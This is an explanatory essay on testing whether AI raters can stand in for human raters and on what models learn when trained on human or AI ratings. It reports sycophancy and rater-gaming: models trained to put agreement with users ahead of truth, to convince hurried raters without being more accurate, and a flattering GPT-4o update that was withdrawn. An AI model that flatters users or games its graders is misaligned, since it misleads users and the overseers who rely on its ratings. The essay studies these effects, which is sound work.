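Readers can misreport how much they enjoyed a story when they rate it. They may want to seem sophisticated, forget how bored they were halfway through, or object to AI on principle. Comparing their ratings with their behaviour is one way to check.

Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, measured how much readers would give up to finish a story that GPT-4 had written in the style of the author Jason Brown. All 654 participants read the same story, but only half knew that AI had written it. The researchers stopped them halfway and asked how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up to read the ending, and how many minutes of typing they would do for it. The computer then drew a price at random, and participants got the ending only if they had offered at least that much. Under this rule, people have no reason to overstate or understate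 what the ending is worth to them.

Participants who saw the AI label rated the story 0.28 standard deviations lower than those who did not. Yet they offered almost the same amount of time and money (a difference of 0.2 cents), and spent only about 2 per cent less time reading. Over a third of all participants said they would pay more for human writing or less for AI writing. In this group, the AI label lowered ratings by half a standard deviation but had no clear effect on what people offered.

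The label may have changed what people said about the story without changing how much they enjoyed it, but the experiment may have been too small to tell. Across all participants, a rating one standard deviation higher went with an offer about 4.8 cents higher. If the label did reduce enjoyment, we might expect offers to fall by 0.28 × 4.8 = 1.3 cents. The reported figures imply a margin of error of roughly 2 cents, so the study could easily have missed a fall of that size.

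Offers don't measure enjoyment perfectly, since someone may pay to find out how a mediocre story ends. The label could also reduce enjoyment. Part of the pleasure of a sad story may come from believing that its author has felt something similar, and a reader who learns that no such person exists may really enjoy it less.

The right test therefore depends on what a developer wants to know. To find out whether the writing itself pleases people, the developer should hide who wrote the story and how others rated it. To predict how people will react to a product they know is AI-written, it makes more sense to tell them that AI wrote the story. In either case, the intended readers should say how much they enjoyed the story soon after reading it. Asking some of them again later would show how stable their answers are, and offering them another story by the same author would show whether they want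 more. To judge whether the prose is well crafted, trained writers are likely to notice more than other readers.

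## How can we test whether an AI rater may replace a human?

Many studies justify using an AI rater by showing that it agrees with people about as well as people agree with one another. Subjective tasks have no single correct answer, so it seems unfair to demand more agreement from a machine than two qualified people reach with each other. A developer who would have trusted either person's ratings also has little reason to refuse equally good ones that cost far less.

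*GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of how well models do professional work, comes close to supporting this argument. Experts in each occupation compared pieces of work without knowing who or what had produced them, and each comparison took over an hour on average. Two experts agreed 71 per cent of the time. An automated grader that OpenAI trained to imitate the experts agreed with them 66 per cent of the time, and was much faster and cheaper.

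*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar argument by Zeng and colleagues about commit messages, the short notes in which programmers explain a change to a program. GPT-4's ratings correlated with the mean of six people's ratings about as closely as two people's ratings correlated with each other, and Zeng and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 performed about as well as a person. But the comparison favoured GPT-4, because a mean is easier to match than one person's ratings.

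### Why a panel's mean is easier to match

Suppose any two people's ratings correlate at 0.50, and an AI rater's correlate at 0.60 with the mean of five people's ratings. By the Spearman–Brown formula, that mean has a reliability of 0.83, so a sixth person's ratings would be expected to correlate with it at √(0.50 × 0.83) = 0.65. The AI rater falls short of this held-out human baseline, even though its 0.60 is higher than the 0.50 correlation between two people.

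The table shows how the same AI rater and the same kind of person would perform against panels of different sizes, assuming people's random errors are independent.

| People in the panel | AI rater and panel mean | One more person and panel mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 0.64 | 0.69 |

The AI rater is slightly worse than a person in every row, but its score rises as more people are hired, even though the rater itself doesn't improve. A researcher who compares its 0.64 in the bottom row with a person's 0.50 in the top row will therefore wrongly conclude that it is much better than a person.

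To estimate the baseline, researchers leave out each person in turn and compare that person's ratings with the pooled ratings of the others. Narayanan did this for SummEval, where the AI rater fell well short of a single expert.

Reaching the baseline shows only that an AI rater can replace one person. In this example, one person's ratings correlate at 0.71 with the judgement that people of this kind share, while the mean of five people's ratings correlates at 0.91. An AI rater as good as one person would therefore be a poor substitute for all five. Averaging five runs of the AI rater wouldn't close the gap, because its systematic errors would remain.

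Agreement among AI raters doesn't show that they agree with people. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used five AI raters to judge emotional support from chatbots. They report a correlation of about 0.84 for the five as a group, which they describe as at or above the ceiling for agreement between people. But on real support conversations, the AI ratings correlated with people's at only about 0.40, or 0.15 on a measure that handles tied scores better. The AI raters may have agreed with each other mostly because they shared a standard that people don't.

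### The Alternative Annotator Test

A baseline shows what to compare an AI rater with, but not how close is close enough. Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, compared AI raters with people on 20 language tasks and used resampling to estimate how well a person could do. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, argue that studies of this kind measure how well models match people but don't say when replacing people is justified. Their test gives a yes-or-no answer:

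1. At least three people and the AI rater rate the same items. Between 50 and 100 items are usually enough.
2. The researcher leaves out one person and checks, item by item, whether that person or the AI rater is closer to the remaining people. A tie counts in favour of both.
3. The person's lead is the share of items on which the person did at least as well as the AI rater, minus the share on which the AI rater did at least as well as the person.
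4. The researcher sets a margin, which is the largest lead worth accepting in return for cheaper ratings. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled raters such as trained students, and 0.1 for crowd workers. The AI rater wins against the person if the lead is significantly smaller than the margin.
5. The researcher repeats this for each person, with a correction for running several tests. The AI rater passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

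Suppose three trained students, Ann, Ben and Cara, and an AI rater each label 100 summaries acceptable or unacceptable. Ann, Ben and the AI rater accept one summary, but Cara rejects it. If the researcher leaves out Cara, the AI rater agrees with both remaining students and Cara agrees with neither, so the AI rater is closer to them. If the researcher leaves out Ann, she and the AI rater tie, because both agree with Ben and disagree with Cara.

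The results for all 100 summaries might look like this:

| Person left out | AI closer | Person closer | Tie | Person's lead | Chance of a lead this small if the true lead were 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 4 | 14 | 82 | 0.10 | 12% |
| Ben | 12 | 14 | 74 | 0.02 | 0.6% |
| Cara | 18 | 14 | 68 | −0.04 | 0.1% |

Ann did at least as well as the AI rater on 96 summaries (14 + 82), and the AI rater did at least as well as Ann on 86 (4 + 82), so Ann's lead is 0.10. With 100 summaries, the standard error is about 0.04, so her true lead could easily be 0.15, and the AI rater therefore doesn't win against her. It still wins against Ben and Cara after the correction for three tests, so it passes with wins against two of the three people.

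The AI rater passes even though it contradicted all three students on 14 summaries. With only two possible labels, a person can be closer than the AI rater only when the other two people agree with that person, so the same 14 summaries count in every row. The result also depends on the margin. With a margin of 0.1, the AI rater would win only against Cara and would fail the test. With 0.2, it would win against all three students.

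An AI rater can therefore "win" even if it rates worse than a person. The suggested margins let it fall further behind an expert than behind a crowd worker. Calderon and colleagues justify this by saying that experts are expensive, but they also say that researchers should consider the consequences of mistakes. A wide margin makes little sense if, for example, a hospital hired experts because mistakes are dangerous.

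Calderon and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with some form of prompt, but success varied within a dataset. On images of skin lesions, for example, all the models that could process images passed on questions about colour but did poorly on asymmetry and irregular borders.

A rater that calls almost everything flawless can pass the test even if it can't find errors, because it will match people on most items if most items are flawless. SummEval's experts gave the top score for consistency 89 per cent of the time, while most of the models gave it only about 30 per cent of the time. A small Mistral model gave it about as often as the experts and passed the test for consistency, although its scores across all four qualities correlated with theirs at only 0.12. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving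 more weight to rare scores in such cases.

### What happens when people barely agree

The test is least informative when the human raters agree little with each other. Suppose Ann, Ben, Cara and the AI rater all toss coins instead of reading the summaries. On average, nobody has a lead. With 100 summaries, each measured lead will typically be within about 0.05 of zero, far below a margin of 0.2, so the AI rater will nearly always pass.

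Calderon and colleagues recommend a smaller margin and more items when agreement is low. A smaller margin helps, but more items would make the coin-tossing AI rater more likely to pass. With 400 summaries, it would usually pass even at a margin of 0.1, and with enough summaries it would pass at any margin above zero. The test measures whether the AI rater is about as good as these people, so a rater that guesses can pass if they are guessing too.

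Low agreement can also make a good AI rater fail. If the remaining people contradict each other, it is hard to tell whether the AI or the person left out is closer to them, and a small sample may not be enough to decide. Calderon and colleagues therefore ask researchers to report who the raters were and how well they agreed, and to use experts where possible. They call for other methods for tasks where people disagree because their tastes differ.

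### The held-out baseline in three studies of software

He and colleagues applied the held-out baseline to three published studies of AI raters. In one, three people scored each of 1,163 short descriptions of computer code. In another, six people scored 400 commit messages for how well they explained what had changed and why. In the third, nine students scored the readability of 124 pieces of code. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha for the AI rater that performed best in each original study.

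| | AI rater and panel's median | People with one another | One person and the others' median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content of code summaries, Java | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Content of code summaries, Python | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Commit messages, what changed | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Commit messages, why it changed | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Readability of code | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.40 |

The AI raters in the last two rows were both below the held-out baseline, even though they agreed with the panel more than its members agreed with one another, which by the usual argument would make them better than people. The code summaries were also scored for conciseness and fluency, so there were nine comparisons in total. The AI rater was below the baseline in all nine, though the gaps for readability and for why a program had changed could be due to chance.

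Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 did not consistently improve on these older AI raters. They were better at judging whether a commit message explained what had changed (0.45 to 0.54, against 0.41 for GPT-4) but worse at judging whether it explained why (0.60 to 0.64, against 0.75).

These results may understate what the newer models can do. He and colleagues reused prompts from the original studies, which might not suit newer models. Alpha is also lower when a rater is stricter or more lenient than the panel, even if the rater ranks the items in the same order. Showing the model scored examples can help with this. When Calderon and colleagues gave models four items, each with the score most people had given it, nearly all the models agreed with people more closely, and two passed on SummEval after failing without examples.

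One AI method, CodeVisionary, did beat the baseline for readability. It has several AI agents score an item separately and then negotiate a joint score. Its alpha with the panel was 0.52, compared with 0.40 for a held-out person, and the difference was statistically significant when He and colleagues scored the method and the person against the same people. The nine students agreed so little that they are a weak standard, but the result shows that the baseline can be beaten.

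### How disputed items create a false advantage

Researchers often look separately at the items on which people disagree, and AI raters tend to do surprisingly well on them. Selecting items this way can produce that result even if AI raters are no better than people at difficult judgements.

Suppose a researcher calls a summary disputed because Ann gave it 1, Ben 3 and Cara 5. Ann and Cara each differ by 3 points from the average of the other two scores, and Ben doesn't differ at all, so the average difference is 2 points. An AI rater that gives every summary a 3, without reading any of them, matches the panel's median exactly. The researcher chose summaries on which these people's scores were far apart, so these people are bound to look inconsistent. The AI rater's scores played no part in the selection, so it isn't put at the same disadvantage.

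He and colleagues tested this by putting a person in the AI rater's place. They held out one of the three people who had scored each code summary and called the summary disputed if the other two disagreed about its content. On disputed summaries, the held-out person appeared to beat the other two by 0.48 in Java and 0.39 in Python. All three were ordinary panel members, so this lead came from selecting disputed summaries. GPT-4-turbo's lead on the same summaries was smaller, at 0.26 in Java and 0.30 in Python.

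GPT-4's apparent advantage in rating commit messages shrank as the comparison became fairer. On the half of the messages where people disagreed most about how well the reason was explained, GPT-4's alpha with the panel was 0.63, while people's alpha with one another was 0.40. A held-out person reached 0.57, which reduced GPT-4's lead from 0.23 to 0.06. When three people decided which messages were disputed and the other three provided the standard, the lead fell to 0.03. GPT-4 still had a small advantage in a direct comparison with individual people, so it may be slightly better on these messages, but by much less than the first figures suggest.

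He and colleagues also propose a single score on which 0 means rating at random and 1 means agreeing with people as well as they agree with one another. The score gives disputed items little weight. When messages are rated on how well they explain why a program changed, for example, the disputed half contributes only 17 per cent of the weight. This makes sense if disagreement is mostly noise, but for fiction it would give little weight to the stories on which readers' tastes differ.

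### Items with more than one defensible rating

A held-out baseline still treats the panel's pooled label as the target. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines what goes wrong when an item has several defensible ratings, a condition called indeterminacy. A person who must answer yes or no may think both answers are reasonable. Their choice then partly reflects how they handle doubt, which an AI rater may do differently.

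Suppose people judge whether each of 100 chatbot replies is toxic. The answer is clear for 70 replies. For the other 30, both answers are defensible, but most people choose "no". AI rater A gets all 70 clear replies right but says "yes" to the 30 borderline ones, so it agrees with the majority on 70 replies. AI rater B gets 15 clear replies wrong but says "no" to the borderline ones, so it agrees on 85. A developer who looks only at agreement will choose B, but if any defensible answer counted as correct, A would score 100 and B would still score 85.

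When Guerdan and colleagues had five commercial models rate the toxicity of online comments, the model that the usual method selected performed 34 per cent worse than the one they selected after allowing for comments with more than one reasonable rating. Their analysis assumes, for simplicity, that everyone makes careless mistakes at the same rate. Researchers can easily capture multiple reasonable ratings by letting raters tick every answer they consider reasonable, or by adding a "maybe" option and telling them when to use it.

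Guerdan and colleagues also recommend testing an AI rater on the task it will be used for. Suppose people call 20 replies out of 100 toxic, and an AI rater also calls 20 toxic, but the two sets share only ten replies. The AI rater's estimate of the share of toxic replies is exactly right, yet if it were used as a filter, it would let ten toxic replies through and block ten harmless ones.

The Alternative Annotator Test has a related limitation. Calderon and colleagues prove that the ideal AI rater under their test always gives the panel's majority label, or the panel's mean if the ratings are scores. Such a rater would pass while hiding minority tastes, as pooled labels do. They suggest modifying the test for tasks where minority opinions matter, such as labelling offensive language.

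### A favourable result from student answers

The most encouraging recent evidence comes from education. Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles*, had 15 models grade 631 answers by German students of economics, medicine and related subjects. The models scored detailed criteria, such as whether a student had named the most likely diagnosis. On 91 of 103 criteria, at least one combination of model and prompt could replace a human rater without lowering agreement within the group. On 90 criteria, at least one combination passed the Alternative Annotator Test with a margin of 0.15. A university could run all of these models on its own computers, so it wouldn't have to send students' work to an outside company.

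These are best-case figures, because a criterion counted as a success if any combination of model and prompt worked. Baumartz and colleagues tried about 50 combinations on most tasks and many more on one. Of all the combinations across criteria, only 15 per cent left agreement unchanged or improved it, and 42 per cent passed the Alternative Annotator Test.

A developer who tries many combinations of model and prompt is likely to find one that passes by luck. If 50 useless combinations each had an independent 5 per cent chance of passing, the chance that at least one would pass would be 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92 per cent. The real risk is smaller because results from similar models and prompts aren't independent, but the test's correction for comparing the AI rater with several people doesn't address it. The developer can avoid the problem by using some of the answers to choose a combination and testing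 it once on the rest.

The human raters also agreed poorly on many criteria, reaching the conventional minimum for even tentative conclusions on only 37 of the 103. In a task about energy saving, alpha was only 0.035 on whether the student had reached a clear conclusion. Baumartz and colleagues acknowledge that replacing a rater who often disagrees with the others can raise the group's agreement even if that rater was right.

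The results are more convincing for some medical criteria on which people agreed closely, because a poor rater's scores would probably have differed noticeably from theirs. But the best combination varied by task and criterion, so Baumartz and colleagues recommend checking an AI rater against people for each criterion before using it.

### AI graders compared with doctors

Comparing an AI rater with professionals avoids some of the problems with careless or unqualified raters. In OpenAI's HealthBench, an AI grader decides whether a chatbot's answer to a medical question meets criteria such as recommending emergency care when needed. To check the grader, OpenAI collected physicians' decisions on the same criteria. According to *MeditronFO* (2026), two to five physicians judged each of the 29,511 items in the collection.

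Studies usually report results as macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". A grader can't score well on it just by always giving the more common answer. The table combines figures from *MeditronFO*, *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) and *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of the test.

| Source and cases | AI grader | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
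| *MeditronFO*, all cases | Gemma-4-31B: 0.698 | 0.672 |
| *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, all cases | GPT-4.1: 0.709 | 0.57 to 0.73, depending on the theme |
| *JHealthBench-L*, 52 cases | 0.667 to 0.674 | 0.728 |

*MeditronFO* makes a fair comparison because it compares both the AI grader and each physician with other physicians' individual decisions. Gemma-4-31B agreed with the physicians slightly more than they agreed with one another. On the 52 cases in *JHealthBench-L*, the physicians did better than the AI graders. The AI graders' figures differ little between the two sets, while the physicians' figure rises from 0.672 to 0.728. Whether an AI grader seems to match doctors can therefore depend on how much the doctors agree about the test cases. With only 52 cases, some of the difference may also be chance.

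Physicians disagreed in about 22.5 per cent of cases, which limits how closely any grader could match them. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* found that the wording of the criteria and the physicians' specialties explained little of this disagreement. Like Basile, it recommends keeping the individual ratings, here so that researchers can tell a mistaken grader from one that agreed with a minority of physicians.

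GDPval's grader agreed with experts 5 percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other. Correcting for chance widens the gap. If random choices would agree half the time, the experts achieved 42 per cent of the possible agreement beyond chance and the grader 32 per cent, about three quarters as much. That may be enough for a quick check during development, but not for choosing between two closely matched models.

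Researchers also need to decide in advance what counts as success, and some rules are too lenient. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) compares an AI grader with three senior physicians on 159 items. It accepts the grader if its macro F1 is at least the lower quartile of the physicians' scores, or if its 95 per cent confidence interval includes their mean. The interval widens with fewer items, so a mediocre grader is more likely to pass a smaller test. The Alternative Annotator Test instead requires evidence that the AI rater is close enough to people, so a small sample makes it harder to pass.

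A test that uses a majority vote as the standard can also be unfair to the AI grader. If three physicians and an AI grader all decided by tossing coins, each physician would agree with the physicians' majority 75 per cent of the time and the AI grader only 50 per cent, because each physician's own vote counts towards the majority. The test should therefore compare each physician's decisions only with those of the other physicians.

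Two graders that agree with physicians about equally well can still give different scores. GPT-4.1 and Gemma-4-31B had almost the same macro F1, but when *MeditronFO* used Gemma to grade answers by gpt-oss-120b, the score on one part of HealthBench was 6.4 points lower than the one OpenAI had published using GPT-4.1. On two other parts, the model scored higher with little reasoning under Gemma than with a lot of reasoning under GPT-4.1. The difference between graders also varied with the type of criterion, so no single adjustment could correct for it. A developer who switches AI graders therefore has to regrade older models' answers before comparing those models with new ones.

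## What do models learn when they are trained on human or AI ratings?

A slight bias in raters' judgements makes the results of a test that uses their ratings slightly wrong, but it can have a much larger effect in training, because the model learns to do more of whatever raised its rating.

Suppose a chatbot answers medical questions in a confident tone half the time and a cautious tone the other half. The confident answers are no more accurate, but raters choose them 55 per cent of the time. If a developer asked these raters to compare an always-confident model with an equally accurate, always-cautious one, the confident model would win by 55 to 45. The models should tie, so this result would be wrong, but not by much.

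In training, a 55 per cent preference becomes a reward gap of ln(0.55/0.45) = 0.20 in favour of confident answers, under the Bradley–Terry model. If β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model, training that fully succeeds leads to:

new odds of a confident answer = old odds × exp(reward gap / β)

The old odds are 1 because the chatbot began with an even split. If β is 1, the new odds are 1.22 and the chatbot is confident 55 per cent of the time, exactly as often as raters preferred confidence. But a penalty this strong would also prevent the chatbot from learning much else, so developers usually set β far lower. If β is 0.05, the new odds are about 55 and the chatbot is confident 98 per cent of the time, even though raters preferred confidence only slightly more often than caution.

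Real training may stop short of this point, but the same arithmetic applies to any feature that raters slightly prefer, such as length or flattery. In an example from *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025), people hardly care which of two synonyms a sentence uses, but the trained model may still use one of them nearly always. The reward does not measure variety, as *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) points out, so developers rely on the penalty to preserve some of it.

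### How confident wording hides errors

Raters' preference for confidence would do little harm if they could still tell when a confident answer was wrong. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested this in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*. Five models summarised news articles, wrote product descriptions and answered how-to questions. The researchers gave the models hidden instructions to sound authoritative in some cases and uncertain in others. One group of crowd workers marked errors in the answers, a second rated their overall quality, and a third rated how assertive they sounded. The researchers also checked a sample of about 300 answers themselves.

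| Hidden instruction | Crowd workers found a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Sound uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowd workers judged the cautious answers wrong three times as often as the assertive ones, while the researchers judged them wrong half as often as the assertive ones, apparently because the cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims. A developer who trusted the crowd workers would have wrongly concluded that the assertive style was more accurate.

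The crowd workers had little time to check facts. They were told to look them up on Wikipedia or Google, but they earned 60 pence for examining each pair of answers for seven kinds of error. Since their median pay was over £13 an hour, a typical worker must have spent less than three minutes on each pair.

General impressions also influenced their judgement. When Hosking and colleagues showed workers an answer to the wrong question, the workers marked it down for factual errors as well as for irrelevance, although an irrelevant answer can be true. A separate group's overall quality scores depended much more on whether a model refused to answer than on whether its answer was correct.

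Assertiveness and overall quality scores correlated at 0.68. This doesn't prove that an assertive tone raises scores, since better answers may also sound more assertive. Training on ratings may make models more assertive. Llama 2, which Meta trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers people rated equally good. But those models differed from Llama 2 in many other ways, so this is weak evidence.

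If training does increase assertiveness, it could also make the next round of ratings less reliable. Raters find errors harder to notice when a model sounds more confident, so its ratings could rise even if it became no more accurate, and a developer who looked only at the ratings would mistake this for improvement.

### Agreement with the user and unearned approval

A model can also earn approval through sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear. Hosking and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, which found that training on people's preferences can make a model put agreement with the user ahead of truth. In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning from human feedback made models better at convincing raters who had only a few minutes to check each answer, but no better at the tasks themselves.

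The problem became public in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model too flattering. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the main reward that was keeping sycophancy in check.

Another weakness of users' ratings is that users know which product they are rating. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) gave each of 162 people one of six models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 and from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Sonnet 4. Participants first saw a page with either an accurate description of their model or a description of a better or worse one from the same company. They then used the model to recreate a picture, write to an employer and invent funny acronyms.

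Before using the model, people who expected a better one than they got rated its intelligence 5.46 out of 7, while those who expected a worse one rated it 4.79. The gap narrowed after they used the model but did not close. The quality of their work depended on the model they actually used, and what they had read beforehand made no clear difference to it.

The researchers also looked at why people's impressions changed. On two questionnaires, the change correlated at 0.47 and 0.50 with whether the model had met their expectations, but at only −0.01 and 0.11 with how good their work was. A moderate relationship with work quality could still exist, because the quality scores were noisy. GPT-5 assigned them, and they correlated at only about 0.30 with human raters' scores, which is also how closely the human raters agreed with each other.

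Morabito and colleagues asked about the model as a whole, while most training data consist of choices between individual answers. Their result still suggests that ratings from users who know a model's name partly reflect its reputation. Laboratories can hide the name from hired raters but not from their customers.

### How training on AI feedback works

Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so developers often have an AI rater supply them instead. Anthropic introduced an influential version of this approach in 2022, which it called Constitutional AI. In its first stage, the model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to written principles, and then learns from the rewritten answers. The second stage uses AI ratings:

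1. The model writes two answers to the same prompt.
2. An AI rater reads both and picks the one that better follows the principles.
3. The developer trains a reward model on these choices and uses it as if they had come from people.

AI ratings only partly replaced human ones. According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025), the reward model learned from AI choices about which answer was less harmful and from human choices about which was more helpful.

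In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), Lee and colleagues trained one summarisation model on AI choices and another on human choices, then asked people to compare the results. People preferred the model trained on AI choices to the original model 71 per cent of the time, and the model trained on human choices to the original 73 per cent of the time. When they compared the two trained models with each other, they preferred each half the time. For helpful dialogue, the preference rates over the original model were 63 per cent with AI feedback and 64 per cent with human feedback. Combining AI and human feedback was no better than using human feedback alone.

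AI feedback was therefore a good substitute for human feedback, judged by people's preferences. But an even split doesn't show that the two models wrote similar summaries. And if both models had learned to exploit the same weakness in the evaluators, such as a preference for confident wording, that would have looked like an improvement in both.

Any fault in the AI rater also passes into the model it helps to train. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a 2026 statistical review with the same title as the textbook, warns that an AI rater's bias or overconfidence can distort the goal of training. It describes newer methods that combine many cheap but biased AI ratings with a few good human ones.

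### Checklists as rewards

Developers can also have an AI rater check an answer against a checklist and use the share of requirements the answer meets as the reward. If a hospital's checklist for summaries has four items, a summary that meets three of them earns a reward of 0.75, and the model learns to write summaries that meet all four. Qualities that aren't on the checklist don't affect the reward, so the model isn't trained to produce them.

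Moonshot AI's 2025 report on Kimi K2 describes how the model compared its own answers to tasks such as creative writing, using written criteria that included clarity and natural conversation. The criteria forbade opening compliments and remarks in which an answer praised itself, to discourage common tricks for winning approval. They also penalised disclaimers and hedging, and Moonshot acknowledged that they might favour answers that sounded confident even when the question was ambiguous. Written rules for an AI rater can therefore introduce the same bias towards confident answers that Hosking and colleagues found in crowd workers.

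### Order, length and the word "creative"

AI raters often favor an answer based on whether they see it first or second, and they also tend to prefer longer answers and answers like their own. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) measured how some of these preferences change as a model is trained. They used two families of small open models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, and had each version of each model compare very short stories written by the other family.

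The researchers asked which story was "more creative" in some questions and which was "better" in others. They also tested whether each model preferred a story to the same words in random order. The table compares the untrained base models with the final versions. The length figures, calculated from the paper's regression results, show how much a story's chance of winning rises if it is twice as long as its rival.

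| | OLMo-2 base | OLMo-2 final | Zephyr base | Zephyr final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average effect of swapping the order ("more creative") | 15 points | 37 points | 15 points | 21 points |
| Effect of double length ("more creative") | 0 points | +7 points | +8 points | +14 points |
| Effect of double length ("better") | −5 points | −11 points | +5 points | +12 points |
| Preferred the story to scrambled words ("more creative") | 95% | 48% | 88% | 40% |
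| Preferred the story to scrambled words ("better") | 100% | 98% | 97% | 98% |

Training generally strengthened these habits, but not always in the same direction. When asked which story was better, OLMo-2 increasingly preferred shorter stories, while Zephyr increasingly preferred longer ones. So a developer can't assume that every AI rater needs the same correction for length.

The trained models were nearly useless on scrambled text when asked about creativity. An intermediate version of Zephyr preferred the scrambled words 87 per cent of the time, perhaps because it treated "creative" as meaning "unusual". If a developer used that version's answers as a reward, a model could score well by writing nonsense. The same version passed when asked which text was better. A simple test with scrambled stories would have exposed the problem. The models were small, and larger ones may not make this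 mistake.

Human raters also prefer longer answers, although the effect may be small. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found a consistent but modest preference for length in human data. Hosking and colleagues' raters preferred longer answers until the answers became repetitive. Training can turn even a modest preference among raters into a strong tendency in the model, as the example of the confident chatbot shows.

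### Do AI raters prefer their own writing?

Arjun Panickssery and colleagues reported in 2024 that the better AI raters were at recognising their own news summaries, the more they favoured them. That could be unfair favouritism, but a good model may also prefer its own summary because it is better. Telling these apart requires an independent judgement of the summaries. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-5 as the independent judge, after adjusting its instructions using a small set of human checks. This is only a partial solution because GPT-5 is itself an AI rater.

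Another possibility is that AI raters favour text they can easily predict, whoever wrote it. Nik Khah and Bahreini cite work by Koki Wataoka and colleagues, who found that AI raters gave such text higher scores than people did. A model can usually predict its own writing easily, so this could look like a preference for its own work. If so, hiding the author's name wouldn't solve the problem, and a rater could also favour text by a different model with a similar style.

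Nik Khah and Bahreini found that training made models' own stories more predictable, but they found little sign that it strengthened the models' preference for predictable stories when judging which of two was better. Their best estimate was that this preference grew by less than one percentage point. With only ten writing prompts, they could not rule out a rise of about five points for the pairs that differed most in predictability. If training did strengthen the preference, models used as raters could push each new generation towards more predictable prose.

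### Random errors and shared errors

AI raters also contradict themselves. Haldar and Hockenmaier had three models compare chatbot conversations three times each. Agreement between a model's own three sets of answers, measured by alpha, was 0.27 for Llama 3.1, 0.51 for a version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.56 for Qwen 3. Qwen 3, the most consistent of the three, gave the same verdict all three times in only 61 per cent of cases. The models were less consistent on this task than when they checked summaries for factual errors.

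In training, as in ranking translation systems, random inconsistency matters less than a consistent bias. Suppose A is the better answer and a rater would prefer it to B 60 per cent of the time, but a fifth of the rater's choices are reversed at random. The rater then chooses A 56 per cent of the time (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2). The reward gap between A and B falls from 0.41 to 0.24, but it still favours A, and the developer can make up for the lost precision by collecting more comparisons. If the rater instead prefers B because it is longer, more comparisons only give the reward model more evidence for the wrong answer.

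Using several AI raters doesn't remove a bias that they share. *Are generative AI text annotations systematically biased?* (2025) had various models label texts for qualities such as rationality and found that the models agreed with one another more than with the human labels. Choosing the model that best matched the human labels did not reliably reduce this bias.

### Have language models become too alike?

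When many answers are equally good, a reward that slightly favours one of them can also make a model repetitive. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended questions, such as a request for a metaphor about time. They represented the meaning of each answer as a list of numbers and used these to measure how similar a model's answers to the same question were. The average similarity was above 0.8 for 79 per cent of the combinations of model and question, while unrelated answers typically scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

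Different models also gave similar responses, with average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a motto about success, two versions of Qwen gave the same one: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that unrelated answers are the wrong comparison. Any two answers to the same question share a topic, so they will score well above 0.2 even if they express different ideas, as when one metaphor compares time to a river and another to a thief. When the researchers tested such pairs, 20 to 32 per cent scored above 0.8. In one of Jiang and colleagues' tests, 61 per cent of all pairs of answers to the same question did. The models' answers were therefore more alike than answers with different ideas would be, but the original comparison exaggerated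 the effect.

It is also unclear how varied people's answers would be. In Schaeffer and colleagues' own sample of 15 models, 80.5 per cent of the metaphors compared time to a river. Many human writers might choose the same comparison, because people have made it since antiquity. The researchers tried to collect human answers online but abandoned them because they suspected that AI had written most of them.

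Jiang and colleagues also investigated whether ratings could contribute to the problem. They had 25 people rate each answer, then compared the average with the scores of reward models and AI raters. The models' scores matched the average human rating less well when the answers were of similar quality or when people disagreed. The researchers worry that a reward model may give different scores to answers that people like equally, so that training leaves only one of them.

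That mechanism is plausible, but the correlations are weak evidence for it. When answers are nearly equal in quality, chance accounts for more of the difference between their average ratings, so any rater's correlation with the average will fall, probably including a held-out person's.

### A preference for typical text

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) suggests that raters push models towards sameness because people tend to like familiar text. The researchers tested this on 6,874 pairs of answers from the earlier HelpSteer dataset. Both answers in each pair had the same correctness score, and the researchers measured how typical each answer was by the probability a base model assigned to its words. Raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful. An answer's chance of being rated more helpful was 17 to 19 percentage points higher when it was unusually typical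 compared with its rival than when it was unusually surprising.

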